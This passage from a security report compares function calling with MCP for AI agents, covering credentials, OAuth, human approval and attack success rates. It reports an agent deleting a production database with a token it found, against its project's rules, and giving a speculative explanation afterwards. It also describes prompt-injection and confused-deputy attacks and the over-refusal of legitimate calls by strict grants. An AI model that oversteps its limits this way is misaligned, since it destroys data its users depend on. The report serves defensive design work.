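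Another option is to check outgoing text for known secrets before a tool runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that does this, but the monitor can't recognise arbitrary paraphrases. Removing the secrets before the model receives them is safer if somebody can list them. Lee and Lee found that protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when the only protection was an instruction in the prompt, and in none when software enforced the rule. But the software let sensitive values through in all seven cases where they were outside the named fields.

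Strict grants can also stop legitimate work. Liu gave live models simulated office and banking tasks, with grants based on each task's reference solution. In the first study, the two designs blocked all ten calls that pursued an attacker's goal, but refused 40 other calls. Many of those differed from the reference solution only in a detail such as a date, title or channel name. In a second study, agents completed 68 of 69 ordinary tasks without the controls, compared with 60 of 68 under one design and 59 of 67 under the other.

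Liu found that 97% of the refused writes differed from the reference solution in substance or used a tool that it didn't include. Strict formatting checks were therefore not the main cause of the refusals, but an action can differ from a reference solution and still be acceptable. An occasional mistaken refusal may be tolerable for a voltage change, but probably isn't for scheduling meetings.

### The target system

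A check in the host or a gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, and an agent with a shell can bypass it, as some agents did in Alier Forment and colleagues' experiment. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) put the check inside an operating system to close such gaps, but six of the 59 routes from agents to the system still reached files or other resources without passing through the gateway.

The target system can check a call however it arrives. In the voltage example, the device's controller can keep the hourly total itself, including changes made by other agents, scripts and human operators. It also has the actual set-point, so it doesn't depend on the host's copy, which may be out of date.

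The controller may receive only the credentials of a shared account. It could then enforce the 5% limit but could not determine which user asked for a change or whether the change was part of the agent's task. The host has that information, so the company should check the user and task there and put both voltage limits in the controller. Checking the voltage in the host as well would catch most bad calls earlier and return a clearer error, but the controller should make the final decision.

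### Either interface, but narrow functions

The same rule can run behind fixed functions or MCP. Mellafe Zuvic's decision function can run inside the application, in a separate process beside it or in an MCP gateway, provided every call passes through it. In Liu's test of copying a file through a real MCP server, the checks in the two designs added only 0.03 to 0.31 milliseconds.

A broader tool needs a more complicated permission rule. For `change_setpoint(device, percent)`, the rule needs a list of devices, two comparisons and a running total. `write_register(address, value)` can write any number to any address in the controller's memory, so its rule must identify the addresses that hold set-points, convert their values into percentages, and block writes to addresses that switch off a safety device or change the nominal voltage. If the agent had a shell, the software would have to predict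 what a script will do before running it.

Son's results suggest how difficult this becomes with general tools. On 101 test requests, the full system scored 0.789 on a scale where 1 means catching every dangerous request with no false alarms. Without its language-model check, the score fell to 0.357. That check took about a third of a second per call, while all the other checks together took about 11 millionths of a second.

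Longer sets of rules can also interact in unexpected ways. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. The system uses the first permission that fits. If somebody extends the first permission to cover A as well, deleting A uses it up, so the agent can no longer delete B but could delete A a second time. Suresh and Gao's policy checker found a similar mistake in a customer-service policy, where two rules together made it impossible to delete a customer's record.

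An MCP server can offer a narrow function such as `change_setpoint`, and a host's built-in functions can include a broad one such as `write_register`. The narrow function needs a shorter permission rule, whichever interface the company uses.

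## Whose credentials a tool call uses

A tool call to another system carries a credential, such as a password, key or token. The credential can belong to the application, the user or an MCP server, and the system applies that owner's permissions.

Suppose Ana works in the northern office of a furniture company and may read only northern customers' invoices. She asks an agent for invoice 7312, which belongs to a southern customer, and the model requests `get_invoice(7312)`. What happens next depends on the credential:

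- **The application's.** The host runs the function in its own process and queries the invoice database with the application's password. The database sees an account that serves every office and can read every invoice. It returns this one unless the function's own code checks Ana's region first.
- **The user's.** When Ana logs in, the host receives a token that lets it act for her. The function sends the token with its request, so the invoice system can identify Ana and refuse.
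- **The server's.** The host forwards the call to an MCP server, which uses its own key. The invoice system sees only the MCP server. To enforce Ana's limit, the host has to prove to the server that it is acting for her, and the server has to check her permissions before it uses the key.

Built-in functions often use the first arrangement and MCP servers the third, but either can use the second. The user's credential works best here because the invoice system already stores Ana's limits. It doesn't suit a job that runs at night with no user present, and it may let the agent do everything Ana can do, which is usually far more than one task needs.

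### One process or several

In a plain function-calling application, the tools often share one process and all its secrets. Suppose the furniture company's host also holds a payment key and an email password. An attacker who exploits a fault in the software that `get_invoice` uses to open PDF files can run code inside the host and read all three secrets. The functions' narrow schemas don't prevent this, because the attacker no longer needs to call the functions. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes running tools inside the agent's own process as simple to build but poorly isolated.

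With MCP, the invoice and payment servers can each hold only their own key, so a break-in at one doesn't expose the other's key if the operator isolates the servers from each other. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a server on the user's own machine has the same privileges as the host unless someone restricts it. A malicious invoice server on Ana's laptop could therefore read the payment server's key from a file. Developers can also separate credentials without MCP by moving a built-in payment function into a small service with its own account.

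The drawback of this separation is that the MCP server also has to check the caller, because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the system behind it receives only the server's identity.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose the furniture company also offers its agent to customers, and one of them asks for another customer's invoice. If the function accepts any invoice number, it becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its own database password to fetch an invoice the customer isn't authorised to see.

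An MCP server with its own key can end up using that key's permissions for any caller that can reach it. Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol doesn't inherently show the server which user a request came from. A token can supply that information, but only if the server uses authorisation.

Identifying the user correctly doesn't always prevent misuse. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration against a server from Atlassian, which makes software for support desks. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains a prompt injection. When an employee asks an agent to work on the ticket, the agent follows the injected instructions with the employee's privileges and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The agent itself is the confused deputy here, and a built-in function that used the employee's token would have the same weakness.

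### How a host gets a token

MCP's authorisation rules for remote servers build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account in another without sharing a password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, explains the rules with an example in which a user asks a desktop assistant for a board presentation from the company's file store, a remote MCP server that the assistant has never contacted.

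A third program, the authorisation server, logs the user in and issues tokens. The file store only accepts or rejects them. The process has five steps:

1. **Discovery.** The assistant sends a request without a token. The file store refuses it with error 401 and gives the address of a document that names its authorisation server. The assistant then looks up how to use that server.
2. **Identification.** The assistant tells the authorisation server which program it is. It can give a web address that leads to a description of itself, so the two need no earlier relationship.
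3. **Consent.** The assistant opens a browser page where the user logs in and approves the access. The request names the file store as the place where the assistant will use the token.
4. **Token.** The browser returns a short code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created before opening the browser, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
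5. **Call.** The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request too. The file store checks the token each time.

An access token needs to name its intended recipient because anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. If the assistant also connects to a malicious recipe server, that server could receive a token with no named recipient and present it to the file store. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires each MCP server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

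The same rule forbids a server from passing the host's token to another system. If the file store keeps its documents with a separate storage company, it must get its own token from that company's authorisation server. Otherwise the storage company's logs could show the wrong party, and a stolen token could work at every system in the chain.

### When one approval covers the wrong program

A second token doesn't remove every risk from a server that relays requests. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a confused-deputy attack on an MCP server that connects many hosts to one outside service, such as a calendar company. The calendar company knows the MCP server by a single fixed identifier, whichever host is behind the request. The attack works like this:

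1. Ana approves the MCP server's access to her calendar. The calendar company stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a program with the MCP server and gives an address the attacker controls for the reply.
3. Ana clicks a link from the attacker. The calendar company recognises the identifier and the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code to the MCP server.
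4. The MCP server creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the calendar as Ana.

Ana approved the MCP server, but she never approved the attacker's program. To prevent this, the MCP server must show its own consent page for each new program before it sends the user to the calendar company. The page has to name the program, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the reply.

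### Scopes and step-up

A token also carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action it permits. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a host starts with `files:read`. If it then tries to change a file, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing scope, `files:write`. The host can request a new token with that scope from the authorisation server, usually with the user's consent, and retry the call. This process is called step-up authorisation, and it means that an agent that only reads files never receives permission to change them.

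An agent can end up with more permission than it needs if the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, because the host then requests every scope in the server's published list. If that list includes an administrator scope, the host may receive it even when it needs to read only one file. Under the guidance, server developers should publish only the minimum scopes needed for basic use.

Permissions also accumulate. During step-up authorisation, the host requests the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that reads files at nine o'clock and deletes one at ten may hold both permissions for the rest of the day. For an action with serious consequences, a designer could instead get a separate token and discard it after the call.

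Scopes are also coarse. A token with `files:write` may permit changes to every file in the store, so enforcing limits on particular files or amounts still requires checking the call's arguments. The guidance lists relying on scopes without further checks in the server as a common mistake.

With OAuth, users normally give consent when they grant access, not at each call. Dissanayaka notes that an agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. A valid token shows that the user approved this kind of access at some point, which is weak evidence that they want this particular file deleted.

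### What changed in July 2026 and what is still optional

The most important new rule is meant to prevent a mix-up attack. A host that uses many MCP servers also deals with many authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one of them may try to make the host send it a code that an honest authorisation server issued. Since July, the host must record which authorisation server it expects to answer. If the reply includes an `iss` field, which identifies its issuer, the host must compare that issuer with the server it recorded before sending the code anywhere. The check can't help if the honest server leaves the field out, which the specification still permits.

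According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a host must also keep separate identifying credentials for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another. The revision deprecates the older way for an unknown program to register itself with an authorisation server, in favour of the web-address method in step 2, but the older method still works. Other changes clarify how to find an authorisation server, keep earlier scopes during a step-up, and request refresh tokens, which let a host get new access tokens without another login.

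The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) stresses that none of these ideas is new to OAuth. The fixes, which Dissanayaka calls "non-negotiable requirements", are required only of servers that follow the optional authorisation rules.

| Rule | Status in the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional |
| Follow these rules on a remote server that uses authorisation | Recommended |
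| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Required of the host |
| Reject tokens issued for another server | Required of the MCP server |
| Pass the host's token to another system | Forbidden |
| Compare the issuer's name when the reply includes it | Required of the host |
| Include the issuer's name in the reply | Recommended, and likely to become required |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
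| Name the missing scope when refusing a call | Recommended |

The rules from the third row down apply only where a server has adopted the scheme. Local servers that exchange messages with the host through standard input and output shouldn't use it. They take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives from the operating system or the host when it starts. A host that passes its whole environment to every local server therefore gives each of them all the secrets in it.

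### A handle is a name

The identifiers that replaced sessions, such as the `basket_id` for a shopping basket, are called handles. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that on a server with authentication, a handle is "a name, not a capability". On such a server, the `basket_id` identifies a basket but, unlike a capability, does not give access to whoever holds it.

Suppose Ana's basket has the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3` and another customer guesses or copies it. If the server looks up the basket by identifier alone, that customer can change Ana's order. The server should instead store the basket under both Ana's user ID and the basket identifier, and take the user ID for each lookup from the caller's verified token. Another customer who presents the same identifier then finds no basket.

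This matters more for agents than for ordinary web applications, because the handle passes through the model's input and a prompt injection could make the model reveal it. On a server without authentication, the handle is the only proof of ownership. The specification advises, but doesn't require, making such handles long, random and temporary. The separate security guidance does forbid servers with authorisation from treating a handle as proof of identity.

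### Caller identity confusion

Huang and colleagues studied how often MCP servers fail to tell their callers apart, a failure they call caller identity confusion. They found that some servers don't check authorisation at all. Many check it once, store the result and then accept calls from anyone. A smaller number tie the authorisation to a particular caller and check again when a new caller appears. An attacker can exploit caller identity confusion without stealing a credential, because the server already holds one and will use it for whoever calls.

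The MCPAuthChecker software first finds the point in a server's source code where a tool call starts to run. This is difficult because developers register tools in at least seven different ways. The software then follows each path from that point to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check that applies to the current call. If a check may only consult a stored result, the software makes test calls and records whether they succeed.

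The researchers judged authorisation insecure in 2,846 of 6,137 servers (46.4%) because it was missing, stored or reused. The share was 52% among servers for software developers, and the problem was also common in popular projects.

These figures count servers with the weakness, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The attack works only if a legitimate user has already authorised the server and the attacker can send it calls. An attacker can't send calls to a local server that accepts messages only from the host that started it. A smaller check gives more direct evidence of danger. Of 87 widely used MCP-related projects, eight had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. Other people had already reported two of the eight.

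Huang and colleagues blame the way developers build servers rather than the specification. They examined only MCP servers, so their study can't show whether built-in functions separate users any better.

### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025. Lyons reported in The Register that the company found a fault on 4 June and kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana told customers that the fault could have exposed some of their information to "other Asana MCP users".

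The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attacker caused the fault. Users may have been able to see other organisations' data, but only the kinds of projects, tasks and other items that their own permissions covered. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists discussions and uploaded files among the material that could have leaked. It also describes the server as leaking for a month, whereas Asana stated only that exposure was possible.

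Asana's incident report didn't explain the coding error, so outsiders can't tell whether it was caller identity confusion. The case still shows how an MCP server adds risk. The new server had to keep customers' data separate by itself, and a mistake there could undo the separation in the product behind it. A function that serves many customers through one application account must also keep their data separate.

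The tokens Asana now issues for MCP applications work only with its MCP server. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but it wouldn't by itself stop a server from returning the wrong customer's data.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Two days later, the company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

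The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request from the command line, which deleted the production data in nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest other backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

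Railway later recovered the data. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used an older route into the system. Deletion through that route was immediate, while the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* corrects Crane's claim that every Railway token is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Railway offered a few scopes, the narrowest of which confined a token to one environment of one project, so a token for staging alone could not have deleted production data. But no scope limited which operations a token allowed, so a token created for changing production domains could also delete production volumes.

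The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can produce such a plausible explanation whatever the real cause, so the token's permissions are much stronger evidence of what went wrong.

The agent made the deletion using a shell and a token it could read, which were enough to bypass both narrow functions and MCP tools. If PocketOS had kept the token in a separate service that offered only `add_domain` and `remove_domain`, and whose files the agent could not read, the agent could not have used the token to delete anything but a domain.

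### A separate identity for each tool

The remedy works in either design. Each tool gets its own identity with only the permissions that it needs, its credential expires quickly, and the target system enforces the limits. Where a person is behind the request, the system should apply that person's limits as well:

allowed actions = what the user may do ∩ what the tool may do,

where ∩ means "included in both". Ana may read northern invoices and approve refunds. The invoice tool may read any invoice but can't approve anything. Together they can only read northern invoices, even if a prompt injection controls the model.

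With built-in functions, the host can run each sensitive function in a separate process that gets its own token just before the call. With MCP, each server can have its own credential for the system behind it. An Agentic AI Foundation article recommends limiting a server's token to what its tools need and separating reading from writing. Its example is GitHub's setup for automated agents, where the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes.

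A short token lifetime protects mainly against misuse of leftover credentials. A five-minute token would probably have expired long before the PocketOS agent found it in a file. A short lifetime protects much less against misuse during the task, because a nine-second deletion can finish well before the token expires. Refresh tokens last longer than the access tokens they renew, so the host has to store them at least as carefully.

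More identities also mean more accounts to create, review and remove. The target system also has to support sufficiently narrow limits. If it doesn't, as at Railway, the designer can put a small service in front of it that holds the broad credential and performs only the permitted operations.

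## How a person approves or refuses a call

Even a tool with a narrow credential can make a call that nobody wanted. Ana is allowed to approve refunds, so an agent acting for her can request a refund that she would have rejected. With human approval, the host shows her the call first and runs it only if she accepts. If she refuses, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and can try something else.

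Under the Model Context Protocol specification, "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny calls. Hosts should also prompt the user for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD only a recommendation, so a host can comply without ever seeking approval. Nevertheless, Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found call-by-call approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they reviewed.

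### From a prompt to a permission

Suppose an electricity company's agent can call `open_breaker(id)`, which cuts the current on one line. The designer first decides which calls the host holds for a person's approval. Holding every call produces many approval requests, while holding only calls that change the system, such as this one, requires a reliable list of the tools that can make changes.

A product may not follow the permission setting a user chooses. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the logged call contained `approvalRequired: false`.

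The approval prompt should show the call's actual arguments and describe the call in wording written by the host's developers. A hijacked model could describe its call misleadingly, and an MCP tool's display title comes from the server's developers. The host must apply the approval only to what the person saw. If the breaker number changes while the call waits, or the operator replaces the code behind the tool, the host should ask again.

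An approval may last for one call, for a session or until the user revokes it, though users can't always revoke an approval. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no setting that withdrew access to a folder, and old sessions kept their permissions when a user reopened them. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

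### Questions that a person can judge

For `open_breaker(12)`, the host can display "Open breaker 12?" and list the streets that will lose power, using the company's records. An engineer who knows the network can judge that request in seconds. If the agent has a shell instead, the engineer may get a forty-line script that reads breaker numbers from a file and sends a command to each breaker. The engineer then has to follow the code and know what the file contains. A long database query is just as hard to check, because one wrong condition can change which records it deletes.

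A typed function can be just as hard to judge. For example, `write_register(40012, 1)` produces a short question that hardly anyone can answer.

Even a clear approval question can omit information the person needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. When the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the question doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

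They gave 80 volunteers 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
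| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The advantage of the last screen over the log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Real reviewers would see far fewer harmful requests, which could make them less watchful.

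### When one approval covers later calls

Many hosts offer an "Always allow" button that permits every later call to a tool of the same name, whatever the arguments. If an engineer clicks it for breaker 12, on a line that is out of service for repairs, the host will also allow later calls for breaker 40, which feeds a hospital, however carefully the engineer read the first prompt.

A standing approval covers even more when the tool is a shell, because a rule that allows any command beginning with `python` allows any program the model can write in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands. Rules for whole programming languages were common.

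### ConLeash

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a way to limit what a standing approval covers. Their software, ConLeash, sits between the host and its MCP servers. For each call, a language model identifies four things: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. These form the call's boundary. In simplified notation, an approval *B* covers a new call *c* only if

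source(*c*) ⊆ source(*B*), destination(*c*) ⊆ destination(*B*), sensitivity(*c*) ⊆ sensitivity(*B*) and effects(*c*) ⊆ effects(*B*).

Suppose a user lets an agent read ordinary files in `/project/sales` and bring the text into its own context.

| Later call | What ConLeash does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a price list in `/project/sales` | Runs it | Inside the boundary |
| Search `/home` | Asks | Wider source |
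| Read a password file in `/project/sales` | Asks | Sensitive data |
| Delete a file in `/project/sales` | Asks | New effect |

When ConLeash asks the user about a call, the user can choose how widely the answer applies, such as to one file, its folder or the whole project, and ConLeash stores the answer as a rule. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files outside `/project/` to external recipients. ConLeash translates these into fixed rules that no approval can override. The language model only classifies the call, and ordinary code then determines whether to run it, block it or ask the user.

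None of the four parts is a quantity, so an approval for a $20 refund could also cover a $2,000 one. The tool therefore still needs its own cap. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", and its design assumes the MCP servers aren't malicious.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces (sequences of calls) with 3,538 steps, based on 13 real MCP servers. It made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It ran 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the permitted limits. However, the researchers produced the answers used for scoring by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The scores therefore show that ConLeash classifies calls consistently and follows its rules, but not that the rules match what users want.

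The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary, while "Always allow" caught none because of how that button works. They again used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to identify crossings. ConLeash was also slow, taking 4.69 seconds to classify a call unless it had done so in advance.

Sixteen people then used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose a standing approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, where the approval applied only within a boundary, and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts, where it covered the whole tool. With ConLeash, 41.9% of calls needed no prompt because an existing approval covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The study does not report how often participants refused calls that went too far.

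### When users write the rules in advance

Yan (2026) measured refusals in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an August study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task (overreach), such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

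One group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions, let some run and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Call-by-call approval | Automatic review | Rules written by users |
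|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than call-by-call approval and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In the automatic-review group, the reviewing model sent all seven overreach actions to the person, and people made every refusal. The second difference therefore does not compare the rules with a fully automatic system.

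The rules were weak mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time and 15 ran automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

Yan can't explain why this group approved more of the prompts it saw. People who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" blocked. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this.

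Some of the overreach was also mild. In the call-by-call group, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. The money and accounts were imaginary, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own.

### How both findings can hold

Li and colleagues mainly measured whether software detects a call that goes beyond an earlier approval, while Yan measured what people decide when prompted. ConLeash counts such a call as caught when it shows a prompt, even though the user can still approve the call. If it detected 95.5% of these calls and people then refused 59.6% of those detected, as in Yan's call-by-call group, it would stop only about 57%.

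The rules also differed in how specific they were. A ConLeash approval starts from a real call, with a particular folder or recipient on the screen, whereas Yan's participants had to set a rule for "spend money" before they knew what the agent would buy. "Ask" was a sensible choice because "allow" could permit an unwanted purchase and "never" could block the requested airport ride. Yan suggests narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. This is close to what ConLeash does, but neither study tested whether such rules make people refuse more overreach.

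### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Researchers long had to infer how this fatigue affects people supervising agents from studies of browser warnings and consent forms. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan still had to assume the shape of the fatigue curve and called for a study of real reviewers.

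In a test Anthropic published in August, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was arguing for using that classifier by default, and the testers were not risking their own files. The decline may also be partly due to careless testers getting through more prompts and so making up a larger share of those who reached 50. Even so, refusing one dangerous command in seven is a poor result.

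In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about a few larger decisions. They may also reject a plan because they want different work done.

Yan's call-by-call group refused overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Yan's group had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the result is consistent with the argument for using few prompts and asking narrow questions.

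A classifier doesn't replace an approval that sets a boundary. In Li and colleagues' replay, Claude Code's auto mode caught only 6 of the 291 boundary crossings, because it checked for commands that are dangerous in themselves. For example, it allowed an agent to delete a folder in one project when the user had approved work only in another. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

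### When to use a fixed limit or a second person

A fixed limit is better than a person's approval when the company can state the rule in advance. If a 4% voltage change is always too large, the software should refuse it without asking the operator. Asking about every permitted 1.5% change would use up attention the operator needs for harder decisions. A fixed limit is also better for calls that are frequent or can't wait for an answer.

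Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that blocked the violations it found and any call it lacked the evidence to judge. With one small model as the agent, the gate reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the gate had incomplete records of earlier steps, the completion rate for legitimate tasks dropped to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

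Approval is most useful for infrequent calls that depend on information the software doesn't have, such as whether a repair crew is still working on a line. Each approval should cover one call and expire within minutes. If nobody answers, the host should refuse the call, so the company also needs another way to act in an emergency.

Requiring a second person's approval makes sense when such a call is also irreversible or could endanger people, as with the hospital's breaker. The second reviewer should receive the request separately and answer from their own account. The breaker's control system should check both approvals itself, so that an attacker who controls the host can't forge one.

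Adding a second reviewer does little if both are tired. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous calls and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 59.6%, they would catch about 84%. The real figures would probably be lower, because the second person may trust the first. Hossain, Yan and Anthropic all tested reviewers working alone, so their studies don't show how much a second person helps.

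## How often attacks succeed against each design

People approve many dangerous calls, so it matters how often an attacker can get an agent to make one. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared function calling and MCP directly, testing seven models with finance and healthcare tools in 3,250 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP.

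Both designs used the same models, equivalent tools and the default settings from the official documentation. Each scenario ran three times. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each attack had worked, and its input did not identify which design had produced the response. Human experts checked 300 cases and largely agreed with its verdicts.

The order reverses for one of the two kinds of attack in the study. Attacks on the surrounding software tamper with data passing between components, for example by changing a transfer amount or adding an unauthorised tool to the list. Attacks on the model use prompt injection.

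| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to function calling's design, which keeps tool definitions, execution and credentials together, so one altered message can affect all of them. They think the result in the second row arises because MCP passes more context to the model. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

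Combining several attack techniques raised the success rate against function calling from 56% to 70% but lowered it against MCP from 60% to 51.32%. The paper later gives different rates for simple attacks, 45.3% for function calling and 38.7% for MCP, which put function calling above MCP instead of below it.

Chained attacks, which pass through several parts of the system in turn, succeeded 91% to 96% of the time at five steps. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which a chain succeeds only if every step does. A 95% success rate over five steps would require each step to succeed about 99% of the time, but one-step attacks on function calling in Microsoft's Azure cloud succeeded only 35% of the time. The chain figures may measure something easier to achieve, such as at least one step succeeding.

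### What the overall figure depends on

The overall figure depends on the mix of attacks. If *w* is the share of attacks that target the surrounding software, the success rates are

function calling: 87.98*w* + 59(1 − *w*)

MCP: 57*w* + 68.28(1 − *w*)

With *w* at one half, the formulas give almost exactly the published totals. Attacks succeed equally often against both designs when *w* is about 0.23, and less often against function calling when *w* is lower. If only one attack in ten targeted the software, attacks would succeed about 62% of the time against function calling and 67% against MCP. The researchers also chose the mix of 40% simple, 30% combined and 30% chained attacks.

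Some of the software attacks assume the attacker can already change messages between the host and the model. Encryption normally prevents this, so the attacker would first have to break into the host or a relay that handles the messages. From there the attacker can write any tool call directly, however well the model resists manipulation. A limit in the target system would still apply, but the test used default settings, which left out most of the hardening an operational system should have.

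The models, which included o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, are also out of date. Gasmi and colleagues call their results a snapshot and note that they tested only cloud services from two providers. The study therefore doesn't show that MCP is safer in a well-built system, though it is better evidence that typed functions with default settings are easy to attack.

### A comparison with the opposite result

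In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct function calls and 52.8% with MCP. They used 847 scenarios, three models, and equivalent tools in both designs. In their threat model, the attacker controls one of the MCP servers or puts text in the data that a server retrieves.

The largest gap was for attacks that use one server to misuse another's tools, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% with the function-calling system used for comparison. Another type of attack used sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the host to run the model on text the server supplies. This attack succeeded 67.2% of the time and had no equivalent in the function-calling system.

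Attacks hidden in ordinary documents also succeeded more often through MCP, at 47.8% compared with 31.2%. This is surprising because a host can give the model the same document text in either design. The gap may come from how the test software presented that text, in which case another host could avoid it. These tests also used old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December 2024 version of the specification.

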